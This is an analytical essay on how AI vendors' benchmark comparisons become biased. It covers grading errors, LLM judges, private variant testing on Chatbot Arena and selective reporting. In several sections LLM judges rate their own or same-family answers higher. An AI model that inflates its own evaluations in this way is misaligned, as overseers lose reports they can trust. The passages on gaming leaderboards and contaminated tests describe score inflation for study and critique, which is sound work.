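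Extra attempts have a more predictable effect. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 74.7% of the Toolathlon tasks on an average attempt, and Opus 5 solved 80.6%. If Sonnet had three attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed, its score would be 84.3%, which would put it ahead of Opus with one attempt.

Limits on time or steps can lower one system's score more than another's. In a test of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reported 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in a footnote that a 300-turn limit had lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's lead is still large, but most leads in these launch tables are much smaller than the 6 points Sol gained.

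A vendor's choice of which version of a rival to test can also change the result. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only approved customers can use Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Astra scored about 58%, so it beats Fable but loses to Mythos. Fable is the right comparison for most buyers, because it is the one they can get. For two other tests, however, OpenAI put Mythos's scores in the columns for Fable, and said so in a footnote.

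### When a rival's own score is fairer

The main argument for copying a rival's existing score is that a vendor may run the rival's model badly. Marie prefers an existing score to a poorly tuned rerun, provided the vendor names the source and the conditions are the same. The rival has a strong incentive to find good settings for its own model, which makes its score harder to beat. Türkoğlu adds that copying is sometimes the only option, because outsiders can't run every model.

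OpenAI's results on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by doctors, show how much a vendor's lead can depend on who tests the competitor's model. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and reported 58.1% for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic had reported 62.1%. Astra scored 63.4%, which is a lead of 5.3 points over OpenAI's figure for Fable but 1.3 over Anthropic's. The two companies used different language models as graders, which may explain the difference. OpenAI's rerun has the advantage of treating both systems' answers alike, but Anthropic's score would have been the tougher comparison.

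A vendor can fairly copy a competitor's score if both vendors used the same tasks, grading, limits and number of attempts, and if the score belongs to a version that customers can use. The harnesses may differ if the claim is about complete products, because someone choosing between products would want each to run in its normal software. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench comparison, for example, compares Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. A claim that one underlying model is better needs a common harness. Epoch AI recommends a standard one for that purpose and warns that customizing the harness for each model can turn into tuning for the test.

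For the first version of Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* sets out a rule of giving each rival the better of its self-reported score and the score Meta measured. For programming and agent tests, where the harness matters most, Meta used self-reported scores first. Taking the better score reduces the risk that careless testing by Meta lowers a rival's score, but it can't make scores from different versions of a test comparable.

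A copied average also lacks the item-by-item results that a paired comparison needs. A's vendor could get these by running B on its 200 questions, and could also invite B's vendor to run B on them. If B scored 80% when A's vendor ran it and 84% when B's vendor did, with the same grading and limits, A's lead would shrink from ten questions to two.

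## How answers are scored and who scores them

A's 170 right answers and B's 160 are only as reliable as the marking. A program can compare each answer with a reference answer, or a person or an LLM judge can read it. Checking by program is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it suits only short answers and can badly misscore even those. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models. On one test, the same output from a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when it had to match the reference answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

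Reference answers can also be wrong. Berriche and colleagues singled out 1,140 questions on which most models' answers differed from the answer key, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It found a mistake in the key for 238 (24%). The share among all questions is probably much lower, because the checker examined only suspicious ones.

A reader has to score longer answers, such as medical advice or a reply to a customer, and readers make mistakes. How much these mistakes harm a comparison depends on whether the reader makes them equally often for both systems.

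### What grading errors do to a gap

Let *p* be the share of a system's answers that are really right. Let *m* be the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that the grader fails, and *f* the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. Then

measured score = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*p*

If both systems have the same error rates, the first *f* cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

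measured gap = (1 − *f* − *m*) × real gap

A grader that fails 10% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones shrinks a real 5-point lead to 3.5 points. It also adds noise, because its mistakes make the systems appear to differ on items where they did equally well. If its mistakes are independent of one another, the discordant share in the earlier example rises from 15% to 28%. Detecting the 5-point lead with 80% power then takes about 1,800 items instead of 460.

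Unequal error rates can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that A and B are both right 80% of the time. The grader fails 10% of right answers from either system, but passes 30% of A's wrong answers and only 10% of B's:

| Share of all items | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 72% | 72% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 6% | 2% |
| Measured score | 78% | 74% |

A gets a false 4-point lead, and a larger test would only make that lead look more certain. This happens even though the grader scores about 88% of all answers correctly, so a vendor that reports only its grader's overall accuracy has not ruled out the problem.

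Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a real example that compares prompts instead of systems. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 answers. But on 300 matched cases, the scorer found a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference rater found a difference of 2.3 points. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the result shows how far two graders can disagree about a difference, but not which was right.

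LLM judges can reverse the order of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two LLM judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B when graded against the answer key, but 12.7 points lower with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other. One judge, Mistral Large, failed about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's. The task was hard because the judges saw only the model's reasoning, without its final answer or the answer key. Some of the failing marks may also have been fair, because a model can reach the right option by bad reasoning.

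If we know the error rates, we can solve the first formula for the true score:

corrected score = (measured score − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample and giving a confidence interval for the result. In a comparison, these rates have to be estimated separately for each system from its own answers. When Fiedler applied the error rates for Qwen's answers to both models, Gemma's false deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0. With separate rates, the interval for Gemma ran from a 64-point deficit to a 53-point lead, which is too wide to be useful.

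### How LLM judges compared with doctors

The Real-POCQi study, in which doctors compared answers to real clinical questions, also tested LLM judges. Feng and colleagues gave three of the competing models the same pairs of answers, without names, and asked them to apply the same five criteria. They then compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the doctors' ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to put in order across the five criteria, and the correlations imply these counts if there were no ties:

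| Judge | Average correlation with doctors | Pairs in the doctors' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of all three models | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

Random guessing would get about 15 pairs right. The judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's poor result to its high ratings of its own answers, which the doctors ranked last on every criterion. The correlations are imprecise because there were only four systems and the doctors rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate.

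The judges also reported larger gaps than the doctors did. Feng and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the judges' instructions may have contributed by reserving ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", whereas the doctors often rated two answers about equal. Random mistakes by the doctors would also have shrunk the gaps they reported, as in the formula above.

LLM judges also differ from each other in how strictly they mark. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three leading models mark the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases using the same marking scheme. Gemini's marks averaged 74%, the same as the doctors', while GPT-5's averaged 59% and Claude's 57%. Claude was the strictest of the three on another set of cases and the most lenient on a third, so no fixed adjustment would make their marks comparable. When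 a vendor copies a rival's score from a test with a different judge, the reported gap between the two products can include a difference of this size that comes only from the change of judge.

### Self-preference

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. To separate bias from merit, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models ranked the same answers. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answered the 620 Real-POCQi questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. The study measured self-preference as how much higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven models did.

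All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The effect was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions, and GPT-5.6 Terra, at 2.22. It was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Counting how often a model preferred its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best.

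The average slightly overstates how far a model raises its own answers, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If all eight models raised their own answers equally, 1.07 of the 1.22 positions would come from a model raising its own answer and the rest from the other models pushing it down.

Simple precautions did little to reduce self-preference. On a subset of questions, it was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Asking only for an overall ranking, without the five criteria, left it at 1.26. It was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated conversations with patients. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' ratings of the answers, so they could not tell whether a model or its seven rivals judged its answers more accurately.

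Judging with a different model from the same vendor may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models, and no judge marked its own answers. Support for an answer was still 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it.

Other research has found less self-preference, or none. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three judges on four medical tasks. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that judges often pick their own wrong answers because they don't know the right ones. They replaced a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge often chose that one too. On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that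 earlier methods had measured, mostly in older models.

Even under this explanation, A would be an unreliable judge of its own contest with B. Without an answer key, A judges least reliably on the questions it gets wrong, which account for all of its own errors but only some of B's. A is more likely to detect B's other errors because they are on questions A can answer. A would therefore mark its own wrong answers correct more often than B's, as in the example with the false 4-point lead, even if it had no preference for its own writing.

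### Human raters

Feng et al. and Buckley et al. both measured LLM judges against doctors' ratings, but doctors often disagree with each other. When two doctors in the Real-POCQi study rated the same pair of answers, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Ratings within one step of each other on a five-point scale counted as agreement, so two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Agreement depends heavily on the task, ranging from 67% to 95% in Buckley et al.'s data.

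Averaging over more raters reduces random disagreement, but not a bias that the raters share, such as a possible preference for longer answers. In the Real-POCQi study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23 points when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer. The +2 figure is uncertain by about 16 points either way, and longer answers may really be better. OpenEvidence won by 17 points even when its answer was shorter, so length alone doesn't explain its lead. LLM judges also ranked longer answers higher in Ansari and colleagues' study, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 positions.

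The choice of criteria can also favour a system. Doctors in the New York University study rated clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst, while those in Feng and colleagues' study rated source quality, on which it did best. Neither study used the other's criterion. In Feng and colleagues' main analysis, the doctors couldn't see the citations, so they had to judge source quality from whatever sources the text mentioned.

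Feng and colleagues left the citations out because the choice and style of sources can reveal which system wrote an answer. In a separate group of doctors who saw the citations, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 35.7 points, compared with 24.7 in the main analysis. Those doctors may have recognised OpenEvidence, used the citations to check the facts, or found cited claims more convincing. Hiding the names does not blind raters if layout, phrasing or sources reveal the system. Testers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which system wrote each answer.

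### Which answers count

A score also depends on how the tester treats answers that the scoring program can't read. One task in Berriche and colleagues' audit asks models to identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw. The program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The test's rule leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 answers gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of what Gemma-4 knows about software flaws, since it scored 70.9% with standardized prompts and a better method of reading the answers.

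Refusals raise the same problem, and better software can't solve it. Suppose that 20 of B's 40 failures on the support questions were refusals:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 170 | 160 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 |
| Score on all questions | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Score on questions answered | 85.0% | 88.9% |

After seeing the results, the vendor can make either system the winner by choosing whether to score it on all questions or only on those it answered. Both scores are legitimate, since a company that wants to automate as many replies as possible may care more about the score on all questions, while one whose staff can take over declined questions may prefer system B because it gives fewer wrong answers.

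### A sound way to score 200 questions

Before seeing any answers, A's vendor should write down the marking criteria and the rule for refusals, unreadable answers and failed runs. It should then remove names and telltale formatting from the answers and shuffle them. An LLM judge that compares answers side by side should see each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, reversing the order changed the winner in 55% of cases.

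The judge should come from a model family unrelated to A or B. People should check a random sample of its verdicts on both systems, including both passes and fails, and the vendor should report the false-pass and false-fail rates for each system separately. The checkers should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

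The sample may have to be large. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two error rates in the 20% to 30% range takes about 292 relevant answers per group. For false-pass rates, only wrong answers are relevant, and A gave 30 and B 40, so no sample from this test could show that the judge treated the two systems alike. With just 400 answers to mark, the vendor would do better to have two people mark them all and a third settle their disagreements.

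## Which models and results get reported

The vendor of model A could score 200 answers correctly and still mislead readers by testing ten versions of A and publishing only the best score. In a single test, chance error is as likely to lower A's score as to raise it, but picking the highest of several scores biases the result in the vendor's favour.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose that the ten variants are equally good and that their scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard error of 2 points, as for an accuracy of 80% on 400 items. The largest of the ten errors is below some value *x* only if all ten are:

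P(largest error < *x*) = P(one error < *x*)¹⁰

Suppose a vendor tests ten equally good variants of a model and reports only the highest score. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 points. A single error has a 93.3% chance of falling below 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors, so the chance that all ten do is about one half. The best variant therefore has an even chance of looking at least 3 points better than it is, and the average inflation is 3.1 points, or 1.54 standard errors. An equally good rival that takes the test once, with an independent error of its own, will come first only one time in eleven.

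Picking the best of ten variants inflates its score less when all the variants answer the same items because, as in any paired comparison, only the errors that differ between them affect the ranking. If any two variants disagree on 10% of the 400 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points. Each variant's share of that error is 1.6/√2, or 1.1 points, so the best of ten looks 1.54 × 1.1, or 1.7 points, too good.

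| Variants tested | Average inflation, independent errors | Average inflation, same 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |

The first few variants do most of the damage, because the inflation grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

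Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. If the true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten independent tests will score 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that gap is real improvement while the rest is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) checked this kind of calculation by having small language models rewrite their own instructions and keeping the best of four rewrites on a small test. The winner's score was inflated by about as much as the noise implied.

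Selecting the winner also inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest error on a test of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. The inflation would have been nearly 5 points if all 173 entrants had been equally good and had independent errors, but most were far behind the leaders and all attempted the same 500 tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

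### Choosing among tests, categories and measures

A vendor with only one model can get the same effect by choosing among results. Suppose that A and B are equally good and disagree on 15% of items, and that A's vendor runs eight separate 200-item tests. A will win about four of them, by an average of 2.2 points. A launch table with only those four would make A look consistently better. If the vendor reported only A's best result, the lead would average 3.9 points.

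Selecting categories within a test is more tempting because each category has fewer items, which makes its scores noisier. If the vendor splits one 200-item test into eight categories of 25, A will lead by about 11 points on average in its best category. A reader who sees only the finished table cannot correct for multiple comparisons.

Different measures of the same answers tend to rise and fall together, so a vendor usually gains less by choosing among them. The choice can still change the winner when the gap is small. On OSWorld 2.0, Muse Spark 1.3 trailed Claude Opus 5 on partial scores but narrowly led on binary ones. Meta published both, but a vendor that published only the binary scores could have advertised a win.

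### What developers leave out

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even though Lin and Lin had dropped rarely used benchmarks and models with very few scores. Vendors also differ in which of several similar tests they report. In the median case, only 36% of the models with a score on one benchmark also had a score on the benchmark most like it.

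Lin and Lin tested how missing scores affect a ranking by deleting some of the nearly complete results for 30 older models on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Deleting a random quarter of the scores moved each model by 1.3 places on average. When low scores were much more likely to be deleted than high ones, deleting a quarter moved models by 3.4 places, almost as much as deleting three quarters at random (3.7 places). Selective omission can therefore distort a ranking far more than random omission of the same number of scores.

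Lin and Lin also deleted results to match the gaps in real developer reports. This lowered the correlation between the overall ranking and the models' order on tasks not used to calculate it from 0.23 to 0.08. The drop was similar when they scrambled which benchmarks were missing but kept the number of scores per model, so much of the loss seems to come from having so few scores. These tests don't establish why developers leave results out, and Lin and Lin say that the actual reporting process remains unidentified.

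Reporting the same strength several times can also distort a ranking. When Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark to the data, models moved an average of 5.9 places, and as many as 127, in a ranking based on a simple average of standardized scores. A vendor could exploit some of this effect by reporting several tests similar to one its model does well on.

A missing score can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models score close to the maximum on both tests, so the tests no longer distinguish between them. But cost or marketing could also explain an omission, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone.

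*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for selective reporting across the industry by estimating models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had published a score and once from the rest. If labs were training for the first group or publishing only flattering results, their models should look stronger there. The difference was not statistically significant, which is some evidence against large, widespread distortion, but the test is not sensitive enough to detect a vendor leaving two bad results out of one launch table.

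Readers can sometimes estimate a missing score from the scores that were reported. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid known scores and predicted them from the rest. When two models were at least 5 points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time, but many advertised leads are smaller than 5 points. Finding a second measurement of a reported score is harder. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party.

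### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selecting model variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests between models and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants, with no obligation to publish the scores. It attributed 27 variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 with those on the separate leaderboard for images. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena, and the paper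 discloses this.

The size of the gain from such testing is disputed. The paper's summary reports that trying ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the leaderboard's operators objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The operators' own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The best-of-many calculation gives a similar figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high.

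Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was within the expected noise, which is correct, since it was about 1.1 standard errors. But a vendor exploits this noise when it keeps only the higher score. Two different variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, or about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that difference was probably real.

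Arena correctly argues that a benchmark is meant to find the better variant, and that the luck in that variant's score disappears as new visitors vote. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new ones halves the inflation from luck. But a vendor that can try 27 variants also learns which style Arena's voters like. New votes from the same kind of visitor will not remove that advantage, which is real on Arena but may be small elsewhere.

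The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. In March 2024, Arena published a policy under which it shared an unreleased model's result privately with the developer and then removed the model. In its 2025 reply, however, it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants. Arena says every developer had the same right to do this, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

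Singh and colleagues were also concerned that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the leaderboard's data. Training a model partly on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result does not show an equal gain with human voters.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version tested there differed from the one Meta released. Chatbot Arena's operators said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's head-to-head results, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

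Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times as he left to start his own company that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes him as adding that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had attributed outsiders' trouble in reproducing the company's scores to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. The operators' statement confirms the substitution only for Chatbot Arena.

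Reporting a different variant for each benchmark inflates scores more than choosing one variant for all of them. Suppose a vendor runs ten equally good variants on five tests, each with an independent standard error of 2 points. If the vendor picks the variant with the best average, that average will be about 1.4 points too high. If it picks the best variant separately for each test, every score will be about 3.1 points too high, and the table will combine results from different variants, so it won't describe any model a customer can use.

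### The leaderboard's rules now

Arena still allows developers to test several variants privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026, each variant has an anonymous label and normally stays until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result and removes the variant. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. Developers cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

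The rules also address what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and now shows the range of ranks compatible with each model's confidence interval.

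Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. The current rules include neither, so readers still cannot see how many variants a developer tried. Arena also has a commercial interest here because, according to its *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

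### Charts that exaggerate a lead

A chart can make a small lead look large without changing any numbers. If the vertical axis starts at zero, model A's bar at 85% is 6% taller than model B's at 80%. If the axis starts at 75%, A's bar is twice as tall as B's, and if it starts at 79%, A's bar is six times as tall. A bar chart should start at zero because readers compare the lengths of the bars. A chart of points can reasonably use a shorter axis, especially near the top of the scale, where a 5-point lead may mean a quarter fewer errors.

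Some charts are drawn incorrectly. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, one chart of SWE-bench Verified scores showed a taller bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, which scored 52.8%, than for o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the mistake, and the version on the company's website was correct.

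Highlighting can mislead in a less obvious way. A vendor may print its own scores in bold even where a rival did better, or colour its own bar and leave the rivals' bars grey. Readers then have to compare the numbers to see which model did best.

### How to detect selection

The most direct remedy is for the vendor to list everything it ran, including the variants, settings and tests it left out of the announcement. Even the number of variants would help, because readers could use it to estimate the inflation from a table like the one above. A list of benchmarks fixed before testing would show which results are missing from the launch table. Without such a list, readers can compare the launch table with the vendor's previous one and ask why it dropped any tests.

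A vendor can also keep a lucky pick from inflating its reported score by choosing the best variant on one set of questions and reporting that variant's score on another. If A's vendor splits its 200 questions in half to do this, the standard error of A's lead over B rises from 2.7 to 3.8 points. Writing 200 new questions for the final comparison would keep the standard error at about 2.7.

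## How much a vendor's interest changes its results

Vendors have the means and motive to bias a comparison, but we can't tell from that how far off their published results are. One way to find out is for an outsider to run the same test on the same model and compare the score with the vendor's.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's.

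| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
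| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that systematic over-estimation is rare. The results do make a large average inflation on this test unlikely, but the check could easily miss a small one. Even if its assumptions hold, it would flag a 2-point inflation in any one model only 10% to 17% of the time.

Those assumptions also make the check too lenient. Epoch AI's standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, include chance variation from the choice of questions. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so most of that variation cancels out of the difference between their scores. The scores do agree more closely than the standard errors would imply, with a typical difference of 1.7 points compared with a typical standard error of 2.7.

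A more sensitive approach treats the eight differences as the data. They average +0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 2.0. The only large negative difference comes from Mistral, which had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The seven scores that developers reported themselves average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.1 and a *p*-value of 0.02. Leaving Mistral out is reasonable, but doing so after seeing the numbers makes that *p*-value somewhat less convincing. Developers' GPQA scores are most plausibly about a point too high, which is small but as large as some of the leads in launch tables.

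A study with more data found a larger difference. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at SPAR, a research fellowship for AI safety, compared developers' reported scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 such pairs on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

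The average difference of 5.0 points should be treated with some caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents two scores 0.2 points apart as typical of the average difference, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. The *p*-value for the difference between American and Chinese developers is 0.29 on the project's main page but 0.13 in Donahue (2026), *About This Project*. Language models did much of the matching, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods, including bias in which model versions the project selected.

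The differences also vary widely. If the pairs are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that individual differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is about as much as changing the harness can move a score on a programming test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that choices at every stage of testing can affect the result, so a difference between two testers' results is not by itself evidence of bias. GPQA involves few such choices, which may explain why Epoch AI found much closer agreement on it.

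A positive average could arise because developers choose settings that favour their models, or because independent testers run the models less well than their makers can. Only the first explanation reflects the vendor's interest, and it need not involve dishonesty. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare reporting a favourable prompt to *p*-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. They note that reporting such a prompt breaks no leaderboard's submission rules.

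Whatever the cause, a 5-point difference between vendor and independent scores matters most when a table mixes the two. If A's vendor compares its own score for A with an independent score for B, the difference in testers could account for A's entire 5-point lead.

### What reruns cannot detect

If a developer has trained a model on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, an outsider who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. Launch announcements had widely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the test as increasingly contaminated and recommended another. An independent rerun could have confirmed those scores without showing how well the models would do on new programming tasks.

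*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with those on benchmarks they don't. This comparison has some chance of detecting this kind of inflation, although it is between different tests rather than different testers. Using 19 benchmarks from 2024 and later, the paper estimated abilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about two and a half months of progress at its own estimate of 0.55 units a year.

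To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured how often the two halves differed as much. The *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. The estimate is in the direction one would expect if developers trained for the tests they report, but 19 benchmarks are too few to distinguish a small effect from chance.

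The method also has a blind spot. It models a score as

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If special training raised every model's effective capability on a benchmark by the same amount, the scores would look exactly as if the benchmark were easier. Since the method estimates difficulty from the same scores, it has little chance of detecting a practice that all developers share equally. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, and it is also one of the eight developers whose benchmarks the study classified.

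These three studies compare a developer's results for its own model with other evidence about that model. They don't measure how rivals fare in a vendor's tables, where the vendor can also gain a lead by running the rival's model badly or choosing questions that model tends to get wrong. Medical researchers have studied that problem directly.

### Sponsored drug trials

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) covers 42 reports of head-to-head trials of these and similar schizophrenia drugs, 33 of them funded by a drug company. Two doctors read the abstracts of the company-funded studies, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. In 90% of the studies, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which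 company had funded them.

Heres and colleagues found several possible causes in the full reports, some of which involved doses. A rival drug works poorly if the dose is too low, and causes more side effects if the dose is too high or rises too fast. An AI system's reasoning effort, time limit and harness are roughly comparable to a dose, and a vendor can make a good rival system look weak by setting them badly.

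Other possible causes were the choice of patients, the statistical methods, and the wording of the results. A company can recruit patients who are likely to do well on its own drug, much as A's vendor can fill its test with billing questions. Each trial may then be accurate for its own patients and doses but misleading about the drugs in general.

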